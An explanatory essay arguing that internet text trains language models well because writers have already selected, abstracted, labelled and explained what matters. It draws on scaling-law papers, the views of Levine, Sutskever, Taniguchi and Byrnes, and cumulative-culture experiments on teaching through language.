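# Internet text as already-processed human thought rather than raw data

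## How text differs from a recording of the world

Large language models are computer programs that learn from text, most of which people wrote and posted on the internet. They can translate, write software, summarise a contract and work through a mathematics problem, and no model that learned only from photographs or video has a comparable range. Researchers disagree about why. One proposed explanation is that language models start from material people have already processed, because before writing a sentence a person has usually looked at something, decided what matters in it and found words for it. Instruments capture raw recordings, such as camera footage or a readout of which genes are active in a cell, without a person making those choices.

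### Pretraining and prediction

Pretraining is the first stage of building a model and takes the most computing power. A training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts an enormous body of data well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then adapt the model to particular uses. Since January 2025, a growing share of the improvement in models has come from this later work and from letting them compute for longer before they answer, but their broad base of knowledge still comes from pretraining.

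Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, most of them pieces of words. Researchers also count data in tokens. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) uses them to estimate how much text people have made public, and finds that in large samples of English a token averages about 0.8 words, or roughly four bytes of plain text.

In next-token prediction, a model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The glass fell off the", it might give "table" a probability of 0.25 and spread the rest over "shelf", "counter" and thousands of less likely tokens. The prediction error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token the writer used. If that token is "table", the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.4. With a probability of only 0.01, it would be 4.6. Training lowers the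 average loss over a very large number of predictions. Researchers often convert that average into perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss), which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make the choice as uncertain. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model that reached a perplexity of 13.6 on web text outside its training data.

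Nobody has to mark the right answers in advance for a language model learning to predict the next word, because the text already contains them. This is called self-supervised learning, and it also works in other modalities, or kinds of data, such as images, video, speech and sensor readings. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), He, Chen and colleagues cut photographs into grids of 196 square patches, hid most of the patches and trained a model to fill in the missing pixels. Hiding 75% of the patches worked well, whereas BERT, an early language model, typically learned with 15% of its tokens hidden. More of a photograph has to be hidden because a model can often guess a single missing patch by extending the lines and textures around it.

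Pretraining is useful because of transfer, which is improvement on one task or kind of data that comes from training on another. Transfer can cross modalities. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) compares two language models of about three billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-3B and Falcon3-3B-Base, during further training on images and text together. Their losses followed different paths despite the similar size, and the paper attributes the difference to how much text each model had been trained on beforehand.

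Loss falls in a fairly regular way as models and datasets grow, and a scaling law is a fitted formula for that regularity. The usual form is

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of data. Researchers find the other constants by fitting the curve to a series of training runs. E is the error that remains however large the model and the dataset become, and the exponents α and β set how quickly the rest shrinks. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026), β came out at 0.34 for text and 0.51 for vision. Ten times the data would therefore divide the data term by about 2.2 for text and 3.2 for vision.

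### A falling glass

A two-second video of a glass falling off a table has 48 frames at 24 frames a second. If each frame has 224 × 224 pixels, a common size in this research, and each pixel takes three bytes for its colour, the uncompressed video takes 224 × 224 × 3 × 48 = 7,225,344 bytes, while the sentence "The glass fell off the table and broke." takes 39 bytes.

The sentence "The glass fell off the table and broke" includes what most people would ask if they had been out of the room: what fell, where it fell from, and what happened to it. It omits details that a video would record, such as the shape and colour of the glass, whether it had anything in it, how it turned in the air, where the pieces landed, the light, and everything else in view. A physicist who knew the table's height could estimate the strength of gravity from the video but not from the sentence, though an insurance clerk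 would not need that estimate.

The writer made these decisions with some reader in mind, using a vocabulary that earlier speakers had settled. The writer could also have described the same two seconds as "Dad dropped another one." In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) treat text mathematically as the product of underlying human concepts. They note that a speaker's intent and tone can shape a sentence without appearing in it. The sentence about the glass, for example, could be a report, an excuse or a complaint.

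The clip also reflects choices about where to aim the camera and what frame rate to use. Tong and colleagues sampled their video at one frame a second. At that rate, only two frames of the clip remain, and the whole fall can happen between them, since a glass takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from an ordinary table. Still, such choices determine only where and how often images are sampled, and leave open what in the footage matters.

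Comparing the clip with the sentence shows five kinds of processing that a writer performs, including selecting, abstracting and compressing. Selecting is choosing what to mention. The writer mentioned the glass and the table but not the curtains. Abstracting means treating a particular thing as a member of a category. The object in the clip has a slightly different pattern of pixels in every frame, while the word "glass" covers all of those patterns and every other tumbler, and "fell" also applies to apples and roof tiles. Compressing is putting what remains into few words and relying on the reader to fill in the rest. The fall takes up nine or ten frames but only one word, and the reader infers the noise and the shards.

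Explaining a cause adds something to the footage, which doesn't state why events happened. The example does this only weakly, because its "and" implies that the fall broke the glass, whereas "The glass broke because the floor is tile" states a reason. Labelling attaches a name or a verdict to a particular case. In machine learning, a label is the correct answer that a person supplies with an example, as when an annotator tags a clip "breakage". Ordinary prose is full of such tags, including "broke", though its writers never set out to annotate anything. Labelling overlaps with abstracting, but abstracting forms the category and labelling applies it to a case.

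Writers select, label and explain to very different degrees. A log of who entered a building records selected, labeled facts without explaining them, while a physics textbook contains explanations on nearly every page. Writers also make mistakes. For example, someone who arrives after a cat has knocked something over may write that it fell on its own.

### Quantity, learnability and usefulness

Asking whether the clip or the sentence contains more conflates three questions: how much data exists, how much a model can learn from each unit of it, and whether what the model learns is useful for the tasks people want done.

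Quantity looks like the easy one, but the answer depends heavily on the unit.

| Unit | Two-second clip | Sentence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes, uncompressed | 7,225,344 | 39 | about 185,000 to 1 |
| Tokens, at 196 patches per frame | 9,408 | about 10 | about 940 to 1 |
| Text-token equivalents, at the rate of Villalobos and colleagues | about 60 | about 10 | about 6 to 1 |

The figure of 60 rests on a rough conversion. An earlier estimate had put the information in one image at three or more text tokens, while image models often use hundreds of tokens per image. Villalobos and colleagues chose a middle value of about 30 and counted each second of video as one image. This gave 300 trillion tokens for the world's images and 1,350 trillion for its video, against 510 trillion for the text that search engines index. Using either end of the range would change the image and video figures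 about tenfold. They also acknowledge that the overwhelming majority of the useful information in video may be in the spoken words. For text, they estimate that about 300 trillion tokens are usable once developers filter out poor material and repeat the rest a few times, and that developers would exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032 if the 2024 trend continued.

A large file may hold very little that a model can learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a configuration file full of randomly generated keys, which has many characters but almost no pattern. The paper proposes a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Repetition also reduces how much a model can learn from each byte. Neighbouring frames of a video clip, for example, are often nearly identical. Sergey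 Levine, a robotics researcher and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, made a similar point about robots' recordings in an interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, saying that they take up an enormous number of bytes but probably have low information density.

Scaling laws do not settle how text and pictures compare in this respect. The exponents in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* imply that a developer with a growing computing budget should divide it about evenly between a larger model and more data, for both vision and text. Tong and colleagues found a near-even split only for language. In standard dense models, the best amount of data grew as the 0.63 power of the computing budget for vision and the 0.53 power for language. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each team turned pictures into tokens and measured the error. If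 so, the exponents depend on how the pictures were encoded as well as on the pictures themselves.

A lower loss does not guarantee a more useful model, even for language models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that performance on tasks closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of the cases it re-examined. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) describes chemistry models whose pretraining loss fell steadily as they grew, but in some settings the loss did not predict how well they did on the tasks chemists care about.

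*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews a finding that loss tracks capability across changes in a model's size, architecture and even tokenization, provided that the pretraining data stays the same. A comparison between text and video doesn't meet that condition. The losses are often in different units as well, with log probabilities for text and squared errors in pixel values for video. So the steeper exponent for vision is not evidence that a model trained on pictures will be more useful.

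Whether the clip or the sentence is more useful also depends on the task. The clip would help a robot hand learn to catch, while the sentence would help somebody fill in a claim form. Many of the tasks people use to judge whether a model is general, such as exams, programming and translation, are already in words or symbols.

### The fact to be explained

Predicting text has produced models with general abilities. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) recounts how, within a few years, single language models replaced separate programs for translation, question-answering and summarising, and went on to coding and mathematics. Predicting images and video has produced impressive generators and good vision systems but weaker general abilities, even though the idea of getting intelligence this way is, by Levine's account, older than the idea of getting it from text. The 2025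 paper reports that Google's Veo video model improved rapidly from one version to the next, but that specialised programs still beat the newer version on their own tasks. In July 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and five universities were still asking, in *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026), what the counterpart of next-token prediction would be for vision. Their candidate, generating video from written descriptions, also draws on text. It remains to be explained why text gave models such broad abilities, and why it did so before images and video.

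Levine's essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025) argues that text already contains the results of human thinking, so a language model can copy some of the mind's functions without finding out how people acquired them. A rival view treats text as one kind of data among many. It expects large-scale predictive training on web-scale data, which worked for text, to bring similar breadth in video and other modalities as data, computing power and methods catch up. Others, including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, hold that text leaves out too much and that learning must start from experience. Tong and colleagues call text "a lossy compression of reality", and LeCun said on a podcast quoted by Fortune (2026) that a world model should let an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions".

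## The view that text already contains the results of human thinking

### A camera at the window

Levine told Patel that text has "already been abstracted into those bits that we as humans care about". He contrasted it with footage from a camera pointed out of a window at sky, clouds, water, cars and people. A model that has to predict everything the camera will record can improve in many ways, such as learning the psychology of crowds to guess where pedestrians will walk, or learning the physics of ice particles in the clouds. A person could spend decades on the clouds alone without ever studying the pedestrians.

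A common way of training on images makes this worse. If the loss is the average squared error over pixels, each part of the scene counts in proportion to its area. In a frame of 224 × 224 pixels, a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 25 tall covers 250 pixels, while a sky that fills half the frame covers 25,088, so the sky counts about a hundred times as much. In the sentence "A woman stepped off the kerb without looking", every word is about the pedestrian. A developer can give a video model another target, such as a learned summary of each frame, but training then has to determine what belongs in the summary, a choice the writer of the sentence had already made.

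This argument depends on the model having limited capacity and footage. Without those limits, it could presumably learn both the clouds and the pedestrians. Levine also thinks robots can avoid the problem, because a robot's goal focuses its perception.

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, Levine suggests that language models may have got their abilities by observing the human mind through its writing, in an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". They would then have a crude copy of what human learning produced, but not the process that produced it. Levine thinks models trained on video have lagged because they have to work out the physical world for themselves. The competing explanation is that language models learn the way the mind does. Scientists tend to trust simple theories that predict well, such as Hooke's law, and by the same reasoning, a simple learning algorithm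 that produces abilities like the mind's probably resembles the one the mind uses.

The essay claims much more than the window example shows. Someone could agree that text is well-chosen data and still believe that language models learn from it much as people learn from the world.

Levine's title refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. *The cave allegory revisited* puts GPT in a deeper cave, where it never sees the shadows and only hears the prisoners talk. Either side can use the image. According to The Decoder, *Beyond Language Modeling* used it to argue that language models describe shadows without having seen the objects that cast them.

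### Text as a projection made by people

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave a related account in March 2023, the day after the company released GPT-4. He argues in Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), that a model can predict the next word very well only by representing the process that produced the text. That process includes people's hopes, motives and situations, so he describes text as "a projection of the world".

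The reasoning depends on a link between prediction and compression. A program can compress text by using a model's predictions to give likely tokens short codes. Storing a token then takes about as many bits as the model's base-2 log loss on it, so better predictions make a smaller file. Sutskever bet that a model can keep shrinking the file only by finding the hidden structure in the data.

He had some early evidence. Before the first GPT, OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that one of its artificial neurons tracked each review's sentiment. He also gives the example of a detective novel that ends with the words "that person's name is". Predicting the next word reliably requires following the clues.

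A model might also do fairly well by learning that the first suspect is rarely guilty. *From task structures to world models* (2023) notes more generally that a dataset can be compressed in many ways. Regularities in text come from grammar and from the way people set tasks, as well as from the events people describe. The paper concedes that believing language models recover the causal structure of the world required "a leap of faith" at that time.

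The 2023 wording does not explain why text should be special, because a photograph is also a projection of the world. In November 2025, Sutskever added that people do the projecting. He told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that pretraining data is like "the whole world as projected by people onto text". In the same conversation he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. This fits Levine's picture of models that have inherited conclusions without the means of reaching them, but it would also fit the view that current training methods are simply wasteful.

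Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in about a billion, a ratio of a hundred million to one. They infer that people reason with a small, compressed model of the world, that their writing encodes it, and that language models imitate this compressed model while vision models must start from the uncompressed original. The estimate supports this less well than it seems to, because 10 bits a second is a rate of output, and a person who knows a great deal can still express it slowly.

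The paper also includes a theorem that, under certain conditions, a language model's internal representations are close to a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts behind a text. The experiments tested a consequence of the theorem in several families of language models, using 27 sets of contrasts such as male and female or English and French. But the theorem assumes that human concepts generated the text, and the experiments included no vision models. The comparison with vision comes in the closing discussion, which suggests only that the difference in data "might explain" the difference in behaviour.

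### Taniguchi's model of a society that predicts

Tadahiro Taniguchi of Kyoto University has developed the idea into a mathematical model based on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensations and corrects itself when the predictions fail. In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) extend this theory from one brain to a society and call the result collective predictive coding. They hypothesize that people jointly shape a language that makes everyone's sensations easier to predict.

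| Symbol | Meaning | When a glass breaks in a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| k, K | one person; the number of people | three people are in the room |
| x_k | what person k senses | one sees the fall, another only hears it |
| a_k | what person k does | one reaches out, another turns round |
| z_k | person k's internal representation | taking the event to be a breaking glass |
| m | a message in the shared language | "The glass fell off the table and broke." |
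| p | probabilities running from the message to sensations | on hearing the sentence, people expect shards |
| q | probabilities running from sensations to the message | on hearing the crash, people reach for that sentence |

Curly brackets collect a quantity for all K people, and a vertical bar means "given". Understanding language runs from the message to the senses:

p(m, {z_k}, {x_k} | {a_k}) = p(m) ∏ₖ p(z_k | m, a_k) p(x_k | z_k, a_k)

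The message has some probability of its own, p(m). Together with a person's actions, it makes some internal representations more likely than others, and these in turn make some sensations more likely. Producing language runs the other way:

q(m, {z_k} | {x_k}, {a_k}) = q(m | {z_k}) ∏ₖ q(z_k | x_k, a_k)

Each person forms a representation from their own sensations and actions, and the group then arrives at a message that suits all of these representations. The society as a whole minimises a quantity called collective free energy:

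F = D[q(m | {z_k}) ‖ p(m)] + Σₖ ( E[−log p(x_k | z_k, a_k)] + D[q(z_k | x_k, a_k) ‖ p(z_k | m, a_k)] )

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and E is an average under q. The term before the sum is the penalty for using messages that are unusual in the language. Inside the sum, the E term is each person's error in predicting their own sensations, and the last term is the gap between how that person interprets the situation and what the message would lead them to expect.

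Nobody can read these quantities off other people's brains, so people in the model have to reduce F by talking. The paper's example is a naming game. Two players look at the same object and the speaker names it. The listener adopts that name if it makes their own representation of the object at least as probable as the name they already use does. If it makes the representation half as probable, they adopt it with probability one half. Then the players swap roles. Earlier work had proved that this game carries out the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical procedure, to infer m from what both players have seen.

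The step to language models treats each sentence on the internet as the outcome of such a process:

m ~ q(m | {x_k, a_k over times 1 to T} for all k)

The sign ~ means "is a sample from", and T is the last moment of the experience. Pretraining fits the model's distribution over sentences, p_LM(m), to the distribution of sentences people write, p(m). If the premise holds, p(m) is the average of q over everything the society has sensed and done, so a model of the sentences is indirectly a model of those experiences. When a trained model reads a sentence, it forms its own representation, z_LM, so the chain is {z_k} → m → z_LM. Taniguchi and colleagues infer that the relations among a language model's representations must mirror the relations among people's. They give the old example of word vectors, in which "London" minus "UK" plus "France" lands near "Paris".

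The argument depends mainly on three assumptions. One is that real conversation performs this kind of inference, which the paper calls an open question. It cites a 2023 experiment by Okumura and colleagues in which the naming game predicted how often people accepted each other's names, but naming an object that both people can see is very different from writing a textbook.

Another claim is that sentences are samples from shared experience. Most of a novelist's sentences aren't, at least not directly, and even an honest report usually comes from one witness. Such a report is collective mainly in its vocabulary, which earlier generations shaped.

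The mirroring is also an assumption, because matching p(m) guarantees only that the model produces the right sentences with the right frequencies, and in principle different inner structures could produce the same sentences. Liu and colleagues' theorem supplies something like the missing step, but for concepts rather than sensations, and it works best when a text almost fully determines the concepts behind it. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence for their hypothesis is limited. In *Beyond Individuals*, a commentary from the same year, Taniguchi (2025) writes more cautiously that linguistic structures "may" contain a collective world model.

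### Predicting what a person does next

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on abstraction. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he asks why an AI would output "blah" when "blah" is part of a skilful plan. There must be a reason, because random output would almost never be skilful. For a language model, Byrnes claims, the reason is 99% that a human would output the same thing in similar circumstances. Pretraining turns observations into behaviour, so a model that has seen people write X in context Y will itself write X in context Y. People don't work like this, since someone who hears a friend say something strange may just ask what the friend means.

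In text, the next word is an action that someone took by typing it, so a model that predicts the next line of a proof has also written a line of proof. A model that predicts the next video frame of a falling glass has only produced a picture of shards, which doesn't specify how to move a hand to catch the glass. Film of a skilled cook has the same limitation because it shows the movements but not the muscle commands behind them.

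The arguments from abstraction and from imitation usually support the same conclusion, but they can lead to different conclusions about some kinds of data. Physical Intelligence at first had people steer its robots by remote control. Recordings of this kind include motor commands, so a model that predicts them gains usable behaviour even though nobody has described anything in words. If imitation is what matters, enough of these recordings should be nearly as good a foundation as text. Captions on ordinary footage fit the argument from abstraction instead, since a model might learn from them which things matter even if nobody ever wants it to write a caption.

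*Quick thoughts on language models* explains why training a model to imitate people need not limit it to human ability. A person making up a story can write whatever comes to mind, but a model predicting that story has to work out what the person was thinking. Perfect prediction would therefore take far more than human ability, though the essay leaves open how close current methods can get to it.

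A more serious difficulty for Byrnes's 99% figure is that much of training now happens after pretraining. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on the year's major new stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. In this stage, models developed strategies of their own, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations and going back over their work. Models keep these strategies because the strategies earn reward, whether or not a person would have written the same thing. Sutskever told Patel of talk that, by late 2025, companies were using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

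Byrnes defended the claim in a later post, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. A commenter suggested a weaker claim, that models get their basic concepts mostly from pretraining and that reinforcement learning then reshapes them to varying degrees. This is easier to believe and still gives text an important role, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that sometimes happen, and a model that has learned to imitate people's mathematics will occasionally solve a problem when that training starts.

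### Noise and hindsight

Much of the web is spam, error or lies, which is a problem for the view that it contains the results of human thinking. The best reply comes from a 2022 argument by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) sets out. He argues that text is evidence about whatever caused it, including the author's beliefs and intentions. A post claiming that the moon landing was staged, for example, is good evidence about what some people believe and how they argue, even though it is poor evidence about the moon. To predict such a post well, a model has to represent the kind of author who would write it, which needn't stop it from representing better-informed authors too.

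In Sutskever's 2023 account, a pretrained model completes text as a random web page might, and a further stage of training makes it truthful and helpful. He says this further stage teaches the model no new knowledge and only specifies how it should behave. Developers also filter out much of the worst material before training starts.

These replies change the view somewhat. If true and false text are both useful, whether people thought while writing matters more than whether they thought correctly. The replies also don't cover text written with little thought, such as machine-generated filler, and they can't help with an error that nearly everyone shares. In Taniguchi's terms, a model of p(m) inherits a society's mistakes along with its discoveries, and the text may not show which is which.

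The other objection, which has some merit, is that people arrived at this explanation after language models had succeeded. The hope of getting intelligence from video came first, so researchers evidently didn't start out believing that text was the better material. Sutskever recalls that the hard part was seeing why anyone should train a network to predict the next token.

Sutskever says he believed in learning through compression from OpenAI's earliest days, and the experiment with Amazon reviews came before the GPT models. But compression applies to any data, so someone who held only that belief in 2016 would have had no reason to expect more from text than from video. The claim that people had already done the work of projecting the world does distinguish text from video, but it appears in his later remarks. The success of language models is therefore a weak test of the view, because its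 holders already knew about that success when they proposed it. Results they did not yet know about would be a stronger test.

### What the view predicts

If language models owe much of their ability to thinking that writers had already done, progress should be slower in fields where nobody has done that thinking. Models of gene activity, touch or unlabelled video should need more data and computing power than language models to reach a comparable breadth of ability. Slow progress in a field is weak evidence by itself, however, because many fields without such text are also short of data. Levine estimated that Physical Intelligence's set of robot recordings was one to two orders of magnitude smaller than the datasets developers use for multimodal training. A fair test would hold the quantity of data fixed.

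Adding language to such a field should also help. Levine reports early signs of this in robotics: including web data in a robot's training helped it generalise better, and once a model was good enough, people could improve it further by standing beside the robot and telling it to pick up the cup and put it in the sink. Taniguchi and colleagues predict that when artificial agents with the same kind of body develop a language in a shared environment, each agent will learn a world model and how to act more quickly. They say the evidence for this is still to come, though in one earlier simulation of the naming game, agents formed categories more easily when their partner had a sense that they lacked.

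If text already contains the results of human thinking, an hour of footage with a person's explanation should teach a model more than the same footage with an equal amount of further recording. The benefit should shrink if meaningless codes replace the explanation, and language should help least with things people rarely describe, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. Someone who regards text as just another kind of data would also expect added language to help, but only because extra information usually does.

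## Language as the carrier of accumulated culture

If text contains the results of human thinking, people should also be able to learn those results from it. Psychologists can test this by giving someone a message from an earlier learner and measuring how much further they get. These experiments come from research on cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that improve over generations beyond what one person could invent in a lifetime.

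### The ratchet

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared cumulative culture to a ratchet, a wheel that turns only one way. Someone improves a technique, others learn it accurately enough to keep the improvement, and someone else later adds to it. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who built mathematical models of cultural change, argue that this process explains human success better than individual cleverness does. Even a very clever person alone in the Arctic would be unlikely to invent seal hunting and skin clothing in time to survive the winter.

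Culture can accumulate even when people copy inaccurately. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* (Caldwell, Atkinson and colleagues, 2019) describes a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich in which most people who imitate an expert end up less skilled than the expert, but a few happen to end up more skilled. The next generation imitates those few, so skill rises.

Researchers disagree about what an experiment must show to demonstrate cumulative culture. Some accept any steady improvement from one learner to the next. Others also require a result that a person working alone could not have reached. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review with a new experiment, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) argue that the stricter standard cannot be tested in a laboratory because sessions are much shorter than a lifetime. Under either definition,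 cumulative culture could in principle occur without language.

### Notes for the next player

In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021), Tessler, Madeano and colleagues had 80 people play ten simple video games without explaining the rules. In one, the player had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding monsters. Each person had two lives per game and then wrote a message for the next player, who read it before starting. The players formed ten chains of eight, and part of each player's bonus depended on how well their successor did.

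The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about one and a half levels more than the one before. Later players also needed fewer key presses per level. In a comparison group, people played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the chains got about as far as the lone players in roughly as many lives, so reading a few sentences was nearly as good as having played the earlier lives.

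The messages grew from a median of two sentences to six. About 80% of the edits added text and the rest deleted it. The players who did best changed the messages the most. New sentences about how the objects behaved became rarer over the generations, while advice on general strategy, such as not trapping yourself, tended to become more common.

Concrete descriptions of how a game worked and concrete advice about what to do both predicted that the next player would get further. Sentences in which players described their own experiences or admitted ignorance did not clearly help, although that estimate was very uncertain. Message length made no difference once the analysis controlled for the kind of sentence. This fits the view that processing matters more than the amount of text, since a player's account of their own experience is about as close to a raw recording as a written message gets.

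The experiment had no chains that passed on something other than language, such as replays of the games. Each player's text box also opened with the previous message already in it, so good advice could survive a bad player who didn't edit it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this is itself a kind of ratchet. Writing generally has this advantage over speech and memory, but the result may owe as much to having a lasting record as to using language.

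### Stone tools and spoken instructions

Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, compared language with other ways of learning. They taught 184 adults to make sharp flakes by striking a lump of flint with a hammerstone, a technique that human ancestors were using 2.5 million years ago. Each person had five minutes to learn in one of five ways, then taught the next person in the chain in the same way. The table gives estimates for the first learner in each chain, whose tutor was a trained experimenter.

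| How people learned | Total flake quality | Usable flakes | Blows that produced a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining finished flakes | 13.0 | 15.8 | 3% |
| Watching a tutor | 15.7 | 18.3 | 4% |
| Basic teaching, such as adjusting the learner's grip | 15.4 | 19.6 | 6% |
| Teaching with gestures | 19.8 | 21.7 | 7% |
| Teaching with speech as well | 23.6 | 25.2 | 10% |

Watching a tutor was barely better than looking at the flakes, while speech brought the largest gains. But by the fifth learner, all five groups performed about equally badly. Learners soon stopped passing on correct advice about the angle of the stone, though advice about where to strike lasted longer. The experiment shows that speech slowed the loss of a skill, but cumulative culture also requires improvements to build up, and none did in these chains. Morgan and colleagues suspect that time to practise would have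 preserved more of the skill.

Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, separated speech from gesture and found much less benefit from speech. They taught 71 students the same kind of task. Average flake quality, on their own scale, was 1.7 with no instruction, 2.1 with speech alone, 3.0 with gesture alone and 3.8 with both. Speech alone was not reliably better than no instruction, and adding it to gesture made no reliable difference.

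They also point out that speech did not clearly beat gesture on any single measure in the earlier experiment. Morgan and colleagues found strong evidence for speech only when they considered all six measures together. The later study could easily have missed a modest benefit, because only 11 of its students received both speech and gesture. But it is hard to argue that words alone are a good way to teach someone how to hit a stone.

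### When telling beats showing

Part of the trouble may be that teacher and learner have to perceive the same things before words are useful. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, tested this with a game in which a learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes, with some shapes gaining points and others losing points. A teacher who could see the values helped the learner between rounds, either by typing messages or by playing the same level while the learner watched. Some teachers saw the same colours and shapes as the learner, while others saw only the values.

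| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Typed messages, teacher saw the colours and shapes | 100 |
| Typed messages, teacher saw only the values | 59 |
| Demonstration, teacher saw the colours and shapes | 98 |
| Demonstration, teacher saw only the values | 105 |
| No teacher | 59 |

Messages from a teacher who could not see the colours did not help learners on average. That teacher could say that the top left corner was best, which was true of that level but useless for the next one. A teacher who saw the colours could write that pink circles were valuable. Only learners who received such messages gave the combination of pink and circle its proper weight, because watching a demonstrator pick up a pink circle does not show whether the colour or the shape matters.

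In a follow-up, *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) varied the rule's complexity and found that language taught better than demonstrations when the rule was complex. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, found a similar pattern in neural networks that had to invent their own signals. The networks played a related game with objects that varied in colour and shape. Demonstrations taught better when there were three colours and three shapes, but the invented signals taught better when there were four or more of each.

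Language may have this advantage because a rule such as "red is good" covers many choices that the learner has never seen, while a demonstration in this game showed a single choice among three objects. With three colours and three shapes there are 84 possible sets of three objects, and with six of each there are 7,140, but the number of colours and shapes that a word might refer to rises only from 6 to 12. The networks had no human conventions to draw on, so this advantage doesn't depend on inheriting a language that earlier generations had refined.

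### Improvement without words or understanding

Caldwell and Millen (2009), in *Social Learning Mechanisms and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, found that groups of people could improve paper aeroplanes without teaching. They put 700 people into 70 small groups and kept replacing experienced members with newcomers, a method that *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes as a miniature succession of generations. Some newcomers could watch others fold planes, some could only inspect finished planes, and some were taught. Each of these was enough for the planes to improve.

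Reindl, Apperly and colleagues (2017), in *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information*, asked children aged four to six to build tall towers from sticks and plasticine. The towers averaged 28.6 cm among children who had seen only a finished tower and 28.1 cm among those who had also watched an adult build it. Children who had seen neither averaged 17.8 cm, so an object can evidently carry knowledge without anyone describing it.

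A paper plane is unusually easy to work out, though, because the folds are visible. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, which reports an experiment with baskets, argues that learning from the finished object is less plausible when its construction is harder to see. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment by Caldwell and others in which people could learn simple knots by looking or watching but needed active teaching for complex ones.

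People can improve a technology by building on each other's results without understanding it any better, which challenges the view that text is valuable for its explanations. Researchers in Lille asked chains of five students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Each student had five tries and passed the settings and results of the last two to the next student. Average speed on the last try rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth, and the maximum possible was about 154. Average scores on a ten-question test of why some wheels were faster stayed at around four and a half.

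In other chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Two factors mattered, how close the weights sat to the hub and where the wheel's centre of mass was, and most theories dealt with only one. Students who inherited a theory about one factor tried fewer kinds of wheel, and came to understand that factor better and the other worse.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, dispute the conclusion that understanding stayed flat. When they repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg, the quality of the written theories rose over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Test scores were not associated with either. They conclude that the test measured the wrong skill, because people practised building wheels and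 then had to compare pictures of them. But every participant could pass on a theory, so the results can't show whether the theories made the wheels faster.

Morin, quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, makes the simpler objection that the students never tinkered at random. They avoided settings that were bad in every respect, so they must have understood something.

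Even the students who passed on no theory left a record of two settings they had chosen and the speeds those settings produced, so the next student could keep the better one. The experiment therefore separates selection from explanation, and suggests that selection can improve a design considerably without any explanation. However, the wheel had only two properties to get right. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* argues that refining one design in this way eventually reaches a limit. An ape that sharpens sticks by biting them can learn to bite more skilfully, but the crushed wood fibres limit how sharp the stick can get.

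Explanations also become useful when circumstances change. Henrich's best-known example of culture without understanding is the preparation of manioc, a root that can contain dangerous amounts of cyanide. People make it safe by following a long series of steps without knowing what each one is for. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts the example but argues that someone adapting a technique to new materials will often need to know why it worked. This matters for language models because people often ask them about situations that no writer described.

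Derex and colleagues give language a real but limited role in their review of these results. They find that cumulative culture is more likely when people can learn through teaching or language, and also in larger groups and groups whose members are only partly connected. People do not need to understand accurately why a solution works, as long as they copy successful solutions selectively.

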